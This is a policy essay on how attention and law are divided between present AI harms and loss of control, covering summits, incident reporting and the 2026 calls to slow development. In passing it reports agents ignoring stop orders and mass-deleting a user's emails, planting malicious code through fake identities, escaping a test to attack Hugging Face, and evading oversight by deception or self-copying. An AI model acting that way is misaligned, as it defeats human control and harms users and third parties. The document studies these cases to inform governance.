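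Gebru and colleagues blame the letter's priorities on longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously because so many people could live in it. Price and Connelly's reply does not depend on that view, because it compares the seven people who died on the shuttle with the eight billion alive now.

By 2026, agents that would not stop had also harmed identifiable people. Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, describes how Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure agents behave, watched her own agent delete her emails in bulk. It ignored her repeated orders to stop, and she had to cut it off. Moody recounts how an agent in a test by the UK AI Security Institute tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, using invented identities to persuade one of its real maintainers. These cases make it harder to treat present harms and loss of control as separate problems,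 though they are still minor compared with the harm fraud and deepfakes already do. Krueger concludes that the world should shut down advanced AI development, but that conclusion needs much more support than an incident like Yue's can provide.

### Attention and money are limited

A legislature can pass only a few technology laws in a session. If one of them deals with AI systems that can't be stopped, a law on discrimination may have to wait. On this view, warnings of catastrophe do harm even if they are accurate, because they take up legislative time that the victims of present harms need.

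Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complains that safety fears "completely hijacked" public debate and policy talks that September. This followed the attack on Hugging Face and the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. By Sinha's count, safety fears have taken over the debate at least once a year since the 2023 letter. Ng had already told Stanford Graduate School of Business in 2017 that hype about evil AI was covering up the more serious problem of job losses.

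Price and Connelly call it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. A society can worry about both, but a committee cannot spend the same hour on both. Still, the total attention paid to AI may not be fixed. A scare about runaway agents could bring in politicians and donors who had never thought about AI, and some of them might then take an interest in fraud or discrimination. An article in Lawfare argues that the two concerns mostly strengthen each other's case for regulation, and that neither is likely to get far if the people calling for laws keep quarrelling about why AI is dangerous.

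The events of 2026 support only part of Sinha's case. Attention shifted towards safety in September, but it is harder to say whether that shift set back efforts against present harms. In July the European Union postponed its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, which delayed protection against a present harm. But the postponement came before the September debate and could have had many other causes. Some researchers have tested experimentally whether hearing about one danger makes people care less about another.

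Even with clear proof that concern about catastrophe draws attention away from present harms, people would still have to make a value judgement about whether that is acceptable. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely may accept that other causes get less attention, just as a town may stop repairing roads during a flood.

### Warnings flatter companies and hide who is responsible

A company that warns of its product's terrifying power is also advertising the product. *Nature*'s editorial argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and pushes countries to compete, which weakens the case for regulation. The editorial said this image also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Gebru and colleagues added that describing software as a mind misplaces blame that belongs to the people who built it.

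The attack on Hugging Face strengthened this argument. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that the company had sidelined "very basic engineering practices" that would have prevented the attack. Khlaaf thinks talk of models having their own intentions benefits OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes its products look unstoppable. *Models Don't Go Rogue* makes the same objection in its title. Moody raised it too in September 2026 but still takes seriously the researchers who want development to slow down, so a reader can reject the word "rogue" and still share their concern.

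Negligence may not fully explain the attack. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that in complicated systems with tightly connected parts, some accidents will happen however careful the staff are. If that applies here, basic precautions would have made the attack less likely but could not have ruled out something like it. Kapoor and Narayanan take a middle position. They agree that OpenAI's protections were inadequate and want companies to be liable for what their agents do, but they do not think old security methods will be enough for more capable agents.

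People can be held responsible for what the agents did without settling whether the agents had intentions. If a dog slips its lead and bites someone, the owner is responsible, whatever the dog wanted. Not buying a stronger lead looks worse if the owner knew the dog tended to pull. Krueger uses the language of rogue AI more freely than almost anyone, yet argues that building such systems is a crime and that prosecutors should consider charges.

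Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that companies should answer for their products. The disagreement is over the factual question of whether alarming stories help companies avoid doing so. Sinha reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, which is the kind of race *Nature* had feared. On the other side, the nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November quoted the companies' own warnings against them. A warning can therefore raise a company's value, but it can also add to its legal costs. In either case, we can't tell from the company's motive whether the warning is true.

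### AI is an ordinary technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is the most developed case for dealing with familiar harms first. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which had large effects but left people and institutions in charge. They later stressed in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

Their central claim is that inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them happen at different speeds. Factories had access to electricity for decades before it made them much more productive, because owners first had to rearrange whole buildings around it. In August 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used hospital program for predicting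 sepsis did well in its developer's tests, then missed two thirds of cases in practice, partly because its predictions relied on antibiotics that doctors prescribe once they already suspect sepsis.

The essay argues that slow adoption also filters out dangerous systems. If a robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible runs red lights or steals the clips, its owner will switch it off and have it redesigned long before anyone puts it in charge of something important. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, as a "speculative" risk. By this they mean that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, job losses, inequality and mass surveillance matter far more.

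Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of a speculative risk suggests measuring such risks before setting them aside. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Even though the risk might have been zero, they kept measuring until they settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor also want research that reduces uncertainty, so the dispute is mainly about what to do while that research is under way. The AI Futures Project rejects setting aside a class of risks as speculative. It also rejects the claims that adoption will be slow and that control will be enough without alignment, which means training AI systems to share their makers' aims.

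The 2026 attack exposed a weakness in the argument. OpenAI's agents were still in testing, and adoption cannot filter out a system that does its damage before anyone adopts it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged this in September. The table compares their positions, and its last row draws on a note Narayanan wrote alone that month.

| Question | Position in 2025 | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
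| When do risks arise? | Mainly when people put AI to use | Also while companies develop and test it |
| Will companies take precautions? | Often, because poor control is bad for business, with regulation to fill the gaps | They had been too confident that companies would take even basic ones |
| Whom does AI help in hacking? | Mostly defenders | It may soon help attackers more, so action is urgent |
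| Can people keep control? | Yes, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs | Yes, but only if companies and governments invest enough in it |
| What about AI that improves itself? | Gradual automation is likelier than a sudden leap | A fully closed loop could break human control, and is a good target for regulation |

These are large concessions, but Kapoor and Narayanan do not abandon their theory. They say the attack supports their view that trouble appears gradually, because the agents attracted wide publicity while they were still poor at hiding and far from doing serious harm. This evidence will be less reassuring if agents get better at hiding.

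The evidence on adoption is mixed as well. Narayanan observes that many companies and teams now have AI write nearly all their code, which people a year earlier had expected to transform the industry. Software has come out moderately faster, but it is unclear whether users are better off, and companies still need programmers. This supports the claim that benefits arrive slowly, but it does not show that people will have time to prepare for a stop, because a firm can come to depend on an agent long before the agent makes it more productive. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk Narayanan gave in July 2026, had already limited the theory to a world without a sudden break such as AI improving itself.

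Critics also doubt that the theory addresses the right question. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be closer to right about the labour market in 2035, but argues that the real question is whether AI could change human life more than any earlier technology. Not everyone who worries mainly about present uses of AI welcomes the label "normal technology". Watters (2026) rejects it in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a series critical of AI in education.

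Part of the argument is about political values. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone could accept this principle and still think a catastrophe quite likely. But the principle is hard to apply when doing nothing also exposes people to a risk they never accepted.

### Proposals to reconcile the two concerns

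Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that people were wrong to see the two kinds of concern as unconnected. Price and Connelly later gave an example of a connection. If programs that keep people hooked on their phones worsen a mental health crisis, society will be less able to cope with any other threat.

Prunkl and Whittlestone went further and took the distinction itself apart. They found that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate matters:

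- how advanced the AI systems are
- how soon their effects arrive
- how certain those effects are
- how extreme they are

Biased hiring software is a current system, but it could entrench inequality for generations. The accounting firm's agent is also a current system, and if it ignores an order to stop, the loss is immediate, fairly certain and small. Yet people usually class this kind of failure as a long-term risk. Each of the four distinctions is also a matter of degree, and Prunkl and Whittlestone think the division into two camps has led researchers to neglect what lies in between. Their scheme helps people say what they disagree about, but it doesn't give a funder a way to weigh a small, certain harm against an enormous, unlikely one.

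A funder may not have to choose between dealing with present harms and preventing a loss of control over AI systems. In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas borrow an idea from constitutional law, the incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same measure without settling their different reasons for it. Members of a hospital ethics committee may agree on how to treat a patient although one is religious and another is not. A campaigner against discrimination and a researcher who fears runaway agents could both support a law on audits. Such agreements depend on the measure helping both sides, and the two sides may stop agreeing when someone has to decide the details.

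Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, ask people to separate the evaluation of a particular risk from the politics of risk. Doing so would clear up much of the confusion in the dispute over company warnings. A chief executive may gain from talking about catastrophe, which is a good reason to ask who gets invited to meetings about AI risk, but that gain does not change the chance of a catastrophe. In practice the two are hard to separate, because outsiders often depend on the same companies for evidence about the risk.

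Many such pieces, including Brauner and Chan's *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), call in their titles for taking both concerns seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor are more doubtful about compromise. They support less hostility between the camps and list many policies that would help whichever side is right, but they also identify some that would reduce one danger and worsen the other.

### Which measures serve both aims

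The table applies these ideas to five measures.

| Measure | Use against present harms | Use against systems that are hard to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Shows regulators which products hurt people | Reveals early failures before agents become more capable |
| Limited permissions | Protects private data and money from mistakes and thieves | Leaves an agent less to damage and fewer ways to restart itself |
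| Duty to keep systems stoppable | Lets authorities suspend a harmful product | Preserves the means to halt an agent |
| Publishing model weights | Spreads power among more companies and helps outside researchers | Creates copies that the maker cannot recall |
| Last-resort emergency plans | Very little | Possibly the only remedy left |

Incident reporting has the broadest support. Narayanan and Kapoor count it among the policies that nobody should regret, and note that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists don't find interesting. Companies also have reasons not to disclose incidents. According to Moody, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki, and the company seems to have known about it for months before the public did. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a blog post on the attack, describes a bill from US Representatives Jay Obernolte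 and Lori Trahan that would make developers report critical incidents, publish safety cases (their arguments that a system is safe) and submit to audits.

However, the agreement could break down over the meaning of "critical". If a reporting law covered only disasters and near-disasters, regulators would not hear about a tenant whom a faulty program turned down. A law that covered every wrong answer from every chatbot would produce so many reports that regulators would struggle to find the few that mattered for control. Both sides would gain from a middle course in which companies report serious harm to individuals and any case of an agent ignoring an order to stop, even if it did no damage.

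Limited permissions are simpler. If the accounting firm's agent can read signed contracts but not delete them, neither a mistake by the agent nor a thief who takes it over can delete them. Limited permissions do conflict with one other safety measure. A model can better judge whether an email is honest marketing or part of a fraud if it knows a lot about the user, but that requires access to private data that limited permissions are supposed to restrict. Limited permissions also don't stop a person from deliberately using AI to make deepfakes, since that person has given the software all the access it needs.

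Requiring AI systems to be stoppable would help with present harms mainly if someone also had the authority to stop them. Perez found that in most of the incidents that went unstopped, as with the COMPAS program in American courts, no one had the legal or institutional power to intervene. The AI Kill Switch Act would not provide that power. It covers only very large developers and a short list of grave incidents, so a court could go on using a biased program. A broader law could let a regulator suspend such a program and also require the makers of agents to provide working stop points. The two measures would require different engineering, but supporters of each could vote for the same bill.

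Publishing weights divides the two sides more sharply. Gebru and colleagues object to a few companies holding so much power, and open-weight models are one way to spread it. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour open-weight models for this reason, but admit that such models could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Restricting them could make such a system easier to control, but would concentrate power. A government has to decide which danger worries it more, though it could still allow developers to publish the weights of weaker models and restrict only models with dangerous hacking skills.

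Last-resort emergency plans are the part of this work that most clearly competes for money with efforts to reduce present harms. A scheme to shut down regional networks, or to build licence checks into every AI chip, would do almost nothing for someone whose face appears in a deepfake. Rehearsals and hospital backups avoid this problem, because rehearsals are fairly cheap and the backups help in any emergency. The expensive parts of a plan make sense only to someone who thinks that an AI system nobody can stop is likely enough, or would be terrible enough, to justify the cost.

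## How attention has been divided in practice

In October 2016, a committee of senior Obama administration officials concluded in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". The administration thought that machines able to learn and respond as people do were decades away, according to Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016).

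### The 2016 White House report

MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces the passage in which the committee describes machines that people can no longer understand or control, with human extinction as the worst outcome. The committee set these fears aside without dismissing them, because it thought the government should adopt almost exactly the same near-term policies whether or not they were justified. It recommended dealing with the security, privacy and safety problems people already had, and funding research on later ones. A research plan published the same day listed long-term safety as a topic, so the administration put off laws and emergency planning more than it put off research.

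This reasoning works for measures such as incident reporting, which help against both kinds of harm, but not for measures such as licence checks in AI chips, which take years to prepare and help against only one. It also assumes that governments will adopt the measures that serve both aims. Ten years later, Congress was still considering a bill to make developers report critical incidents, even though people could support it without believing in catastrophe.

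### Four summits

In November 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Three more summits followed, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

| Summit | Who signed the main statement | What it said about control |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China | Advanced models could do catastrophic harm, deliberately or not, and unintended problems of control were one possible cause |
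| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the European Union, without China | Severe risks could come from systems that evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the United States or Britain | It praised the safety work of the earlier summits but concentrated on access, jobs, the environment and market power |
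| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States | It concentrated on spreading AI's benefits, and relied on voluntary measures by industry for security |

The wording on control in the AI summits' statements became more specific in Seoul and then largely disappeared. The name also changed, from "AI Safety Summit" in 2023 to "AI Impact Summit" in 2026. Britain declined to sign the Paris statement partly because it thought the text did too little about national security. At the same summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI.

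This does not prove that governments had stopped worrying. Each host chose its own themes, and many of the countries that joined later had more reason to fear being left without AI than losing control of it. Governments at Bletchley had also commissioned the expert review that became the International AI Safety Report. The report kept covering loss of control after the declarations dropped it, but it only advises governments. When agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment in the summer of 2026, no commitment from the most recent summit covered such a case.

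Sixteen companies had made a firmer promise in Seoul. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below limits they would set themselves, and to publish their plans before the Paris summit. Some had not published their plans when the summit opened.

### Whether warnings of catastrophe distract people

Campaigners against AI's present harms have long suspected that talk of catastrophe draws concern away from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part, according to DIZH, a digitalisation programme run by Zurich's universities. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised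 its benefits, then said how concerned they were about various risks.

Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about bias, misinformation or job losses. In every group, people worried more about the immediate harms. With so many participants, a large distraction effect would almost certainly have shown up. The researchers do not seem to have been looking for a result that favoured those who worry about catastrophe. In a message quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Hoes announced the finding by saying that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom".

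The experiments measured what people felt shortly after reading some headlines. They cannot show the effect of several years of alarming news, or whether concern about runaway agents has led a parliament to pass fewer laws against discrimination or a foundation to move its grants from one problem to the other. Hoes was appropriately cautious in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

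Warnings of catastrophe may have trouble holding the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and find little in such stories that connects with their own lives. The paper reports that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and supports this with a test of messages on 1,063 people. Trippenbach, Scala and their colleagues work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have practical experience of what fails, but also an interest in finding a message that works.

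### How laws and money are split

The legislative record gives no clear sign that one concern crowds out the other. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training the most powerful models to share their safety tests with the government, and it also dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. The EU's AI Act began in 2021 as a law about particular uses of AI. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations and kept the rules on particular uses.

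In 2026 the European Union postponed the duties for high-risk systems, while the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect as planned. But laws on stopping a running system also remain rare, as Perez's survey showed. Competition between the two concerns alone can't easily explain why both received less binding law than their supporters wanted. Opposition from companies and fear of falling behind other countries could hold back either kind of law.

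Spending is harder to divide by purpose. A team that improves the monitoring of agents may catch both fraudsters using the product and agents that have exceeded their tasks, so assigning its salaries to one purpose would be arbitrary. Companies also describe their spending loosely. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and explaining AI's risks, but that phrase is too vague to compare with another company's budget.

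### Why institutions tend to wait

Even officials who accept that a danger is real have reasons to leave it for later. One is that legislators usually act after an injury, which gives them victims to point to and a specific failure to prohibit. American reformers introduced a bill for stricter drug regulation in 1933, but it made little progress for years. In 1937 a company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people, and in 1938 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

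Governments may not know what to prohibit until harm has occurred. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei concedes that even if governments had wanted to act, it was difficult to design the right policies before AI's radical effects had arrived. Many safety advocates, including Anthropic, therefore asked for measures that would keep options open, such as transparency laws and chip export controls. This difficulty explains some of the delay, but the explanation also suits Anthropic, which would have had to obey stricter rules.

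Elections give officials another reason to wait. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with the results of American presidential elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, although the researchers estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. If a safeguard against runaway agents takes six years to build, a president would have to spend money and effort on it in one term, and it might first prove useful under a successor. The successor may also cancel it. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

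Short election cycles can also speed up political attention to AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, observes that 51 days before the midterm elections, members of Congress discovered there were "points to be won" by cracking down on AI.

Successful prevention is hard to prove. Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting programs that stored years as two digits. Few serious failures followed, and many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. Several countries that had spent much less also had few problems, which gave this view some support. Engineers had found and corrected dangerous faults, which was evidence that the danger was real, but nobody could observe what would have happened without the repairs. An official who prevents an AI agent from escaping will have the same difficulty when justifying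 further funding.

A warning that seems to have been wrong makes later ones less persuasive. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its model GPT-2 because people might use it to mass-produce fake news. It released the model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and critics have cited the episode ever since as an example of hype. The caution may have been reasonable given the evidence in February, but outsiders tend to judge a warning by whether the harm arrived, so people who warn too early risk their credibility.

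People can disagree about such a case, as they did over the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. Amodei maintains that the idea "made little sense" at the time because nobody could have put the extra months to good use. He argues that the models were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone much, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This argument is fair for laboratory research but less convincing for institutions, because a government can set up a reporting system, train inspectors or decide who may order a shutdown before a dangerous model exists.

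### The calls to slow down in 2026

Pressure for a slower pace came first from inside the companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that AI companies may soon automate their own research and that the resulting systems could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The statement was published on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. The number of signatories later reached 1,386.

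The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They sought this support because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting although both would gain from cooperating. In a comment published with the statement, one supporter added that such an effort must be international and that a bad version could make things worse.

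In early September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on advanced AI called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further than most company officials had. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer.

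Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and gave two reasons for a change of mind. Progress had accelerated since about the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also shown that a large group of agents could cooperate on something nobody had asked for, and Amodei thought a more capable group with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage. The essay proposes three steps:

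- Companies give outside evaluators continuous access, much like an employee's, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify it.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean leaving enough time between advances to make each model safe and have outsiders confirm that it is. He explicitly does not mean halting training. Slower development would give developers more time to repair weak monitoring and build working stop points before they release something harder to control, but it would not stop an agent that is already running.

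Within nine hours, the leaders of three rival companies had publicly agreed. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work. Musk had signed the 2023 open letter asking for a pause but had not joined the industry's joint calls for a slowdown.

### Objections to a slowdown

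Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks wrote that if they did not, the proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. This is a reasonable test of sincerity, and Anthropic only partly passed it. It committed at once to the first step, admitting evaluators, but that does not by itself slow development.

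Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the competitors write the rules. Karpf notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public on the promise of a $30 trillion market. A company in that position might favour limits that preserve its lead. This is a strong objection to letting the companies set the pace, but not to a slowdown that legislators design and inspectors enforce.

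The most influential argument in Washington was about China. According to Axios, the administration's answer to the laboratories was "We can't pause." Amodei partly agrees, writing that Chinese projects will pull ahead if companies in democratic countries slow down by more than their lead. He hopes for an extra year or two, but the lead may be shorter than that. In July, the UK AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tasks. The lead may be longer in other skills, or for models that companies have not released. But if it is close to four to seven months, companies in democracies could not gain a year on their own, and most of the benefit of slowing down would depend on an agreement with China.

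There were some signs that such an agreement was possible. Veiga reports that Xi Jinping warned in July of the need to keep AI from evading human control. In September the White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A hotline would help each government tell a runaway program from an attack by the other, but it would not limit what either country builds.

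Other critics thought the proposal too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders was pressing for a pause and a law against the most advanced AI. Amodei replied in November that stopping development was neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build the technology first and people would lose its benefits. The companies' apparent unity was already weakening by mid-September, and ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) described disagreement over whether they should coordinate at all.

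### Promises and binding rules

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, President Trump and AI executives signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding" (webindia123, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*, 2026), but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026).

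The table compares the main proposals and promises of these months by what would happen if someone ignored them.

| Step | What it asks for | Who has accepted it | Consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | Tools that would make a coordinated slowdown possible | The signatories, as individuals | None |
| Embedded evaluators, September | Continuous access for outsiders | Anthropic | Bad publicity, if the evaluators can report it |
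| White House accord, September | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Six companies | No legal penalty |
| Amodei's principles for a law, November | Risk assessments, audits, evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing | Anthropic, which has taken some first steps | None unless a legislature adopts them |
| Manchester Compact, proposed in November | Human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks | The British government, as its sponsor | None yet, since governments still have to negotiate it |

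By contrast, a company that defies the European Commission's order to withdraw a general-purpose model can face a large fine. None of the steps in the table could be enforced that way by early December. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering turning its accord into regulation, which would change the answer in the third row.

Voluntary steps can still change what companies do. Anthropic says it has begun working with embedded evaluators, who may notice an ignored alert sooner than investigators who arrive weeks later because they are inside the company every day. But evaluators who see a problem can't stop anything unless the company gives them that power, and the company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes burdensome. The missed deadlines after Seoul are a reason to look for published results before crediting a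 promise.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made the most direct official statement about control on 30 November, when he called on nations to accept that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He was speaking to a parliamentary committee, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will preside over the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and hopes to use the presidency to agree the Manchester Compact. The compact is intended to cover people's ability to intervene, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), so it would address stopping a system more directly than the statements from Paris and New Delhi.

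Governments would find it easier to sign the principle than to carry it out. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. A government that promised to keep humans in control would need a rule for what to do when a developer cannot show that its methods work. The G20 is a better forum for this than an agreement among democracies because it includes the United States and China. However, it works by consensus and cannot penalise a member that breaks a commitment. Britain also plans new cybersecurity reviews and legislation, and a British law could bind companies operating there whatever the G20 decides.
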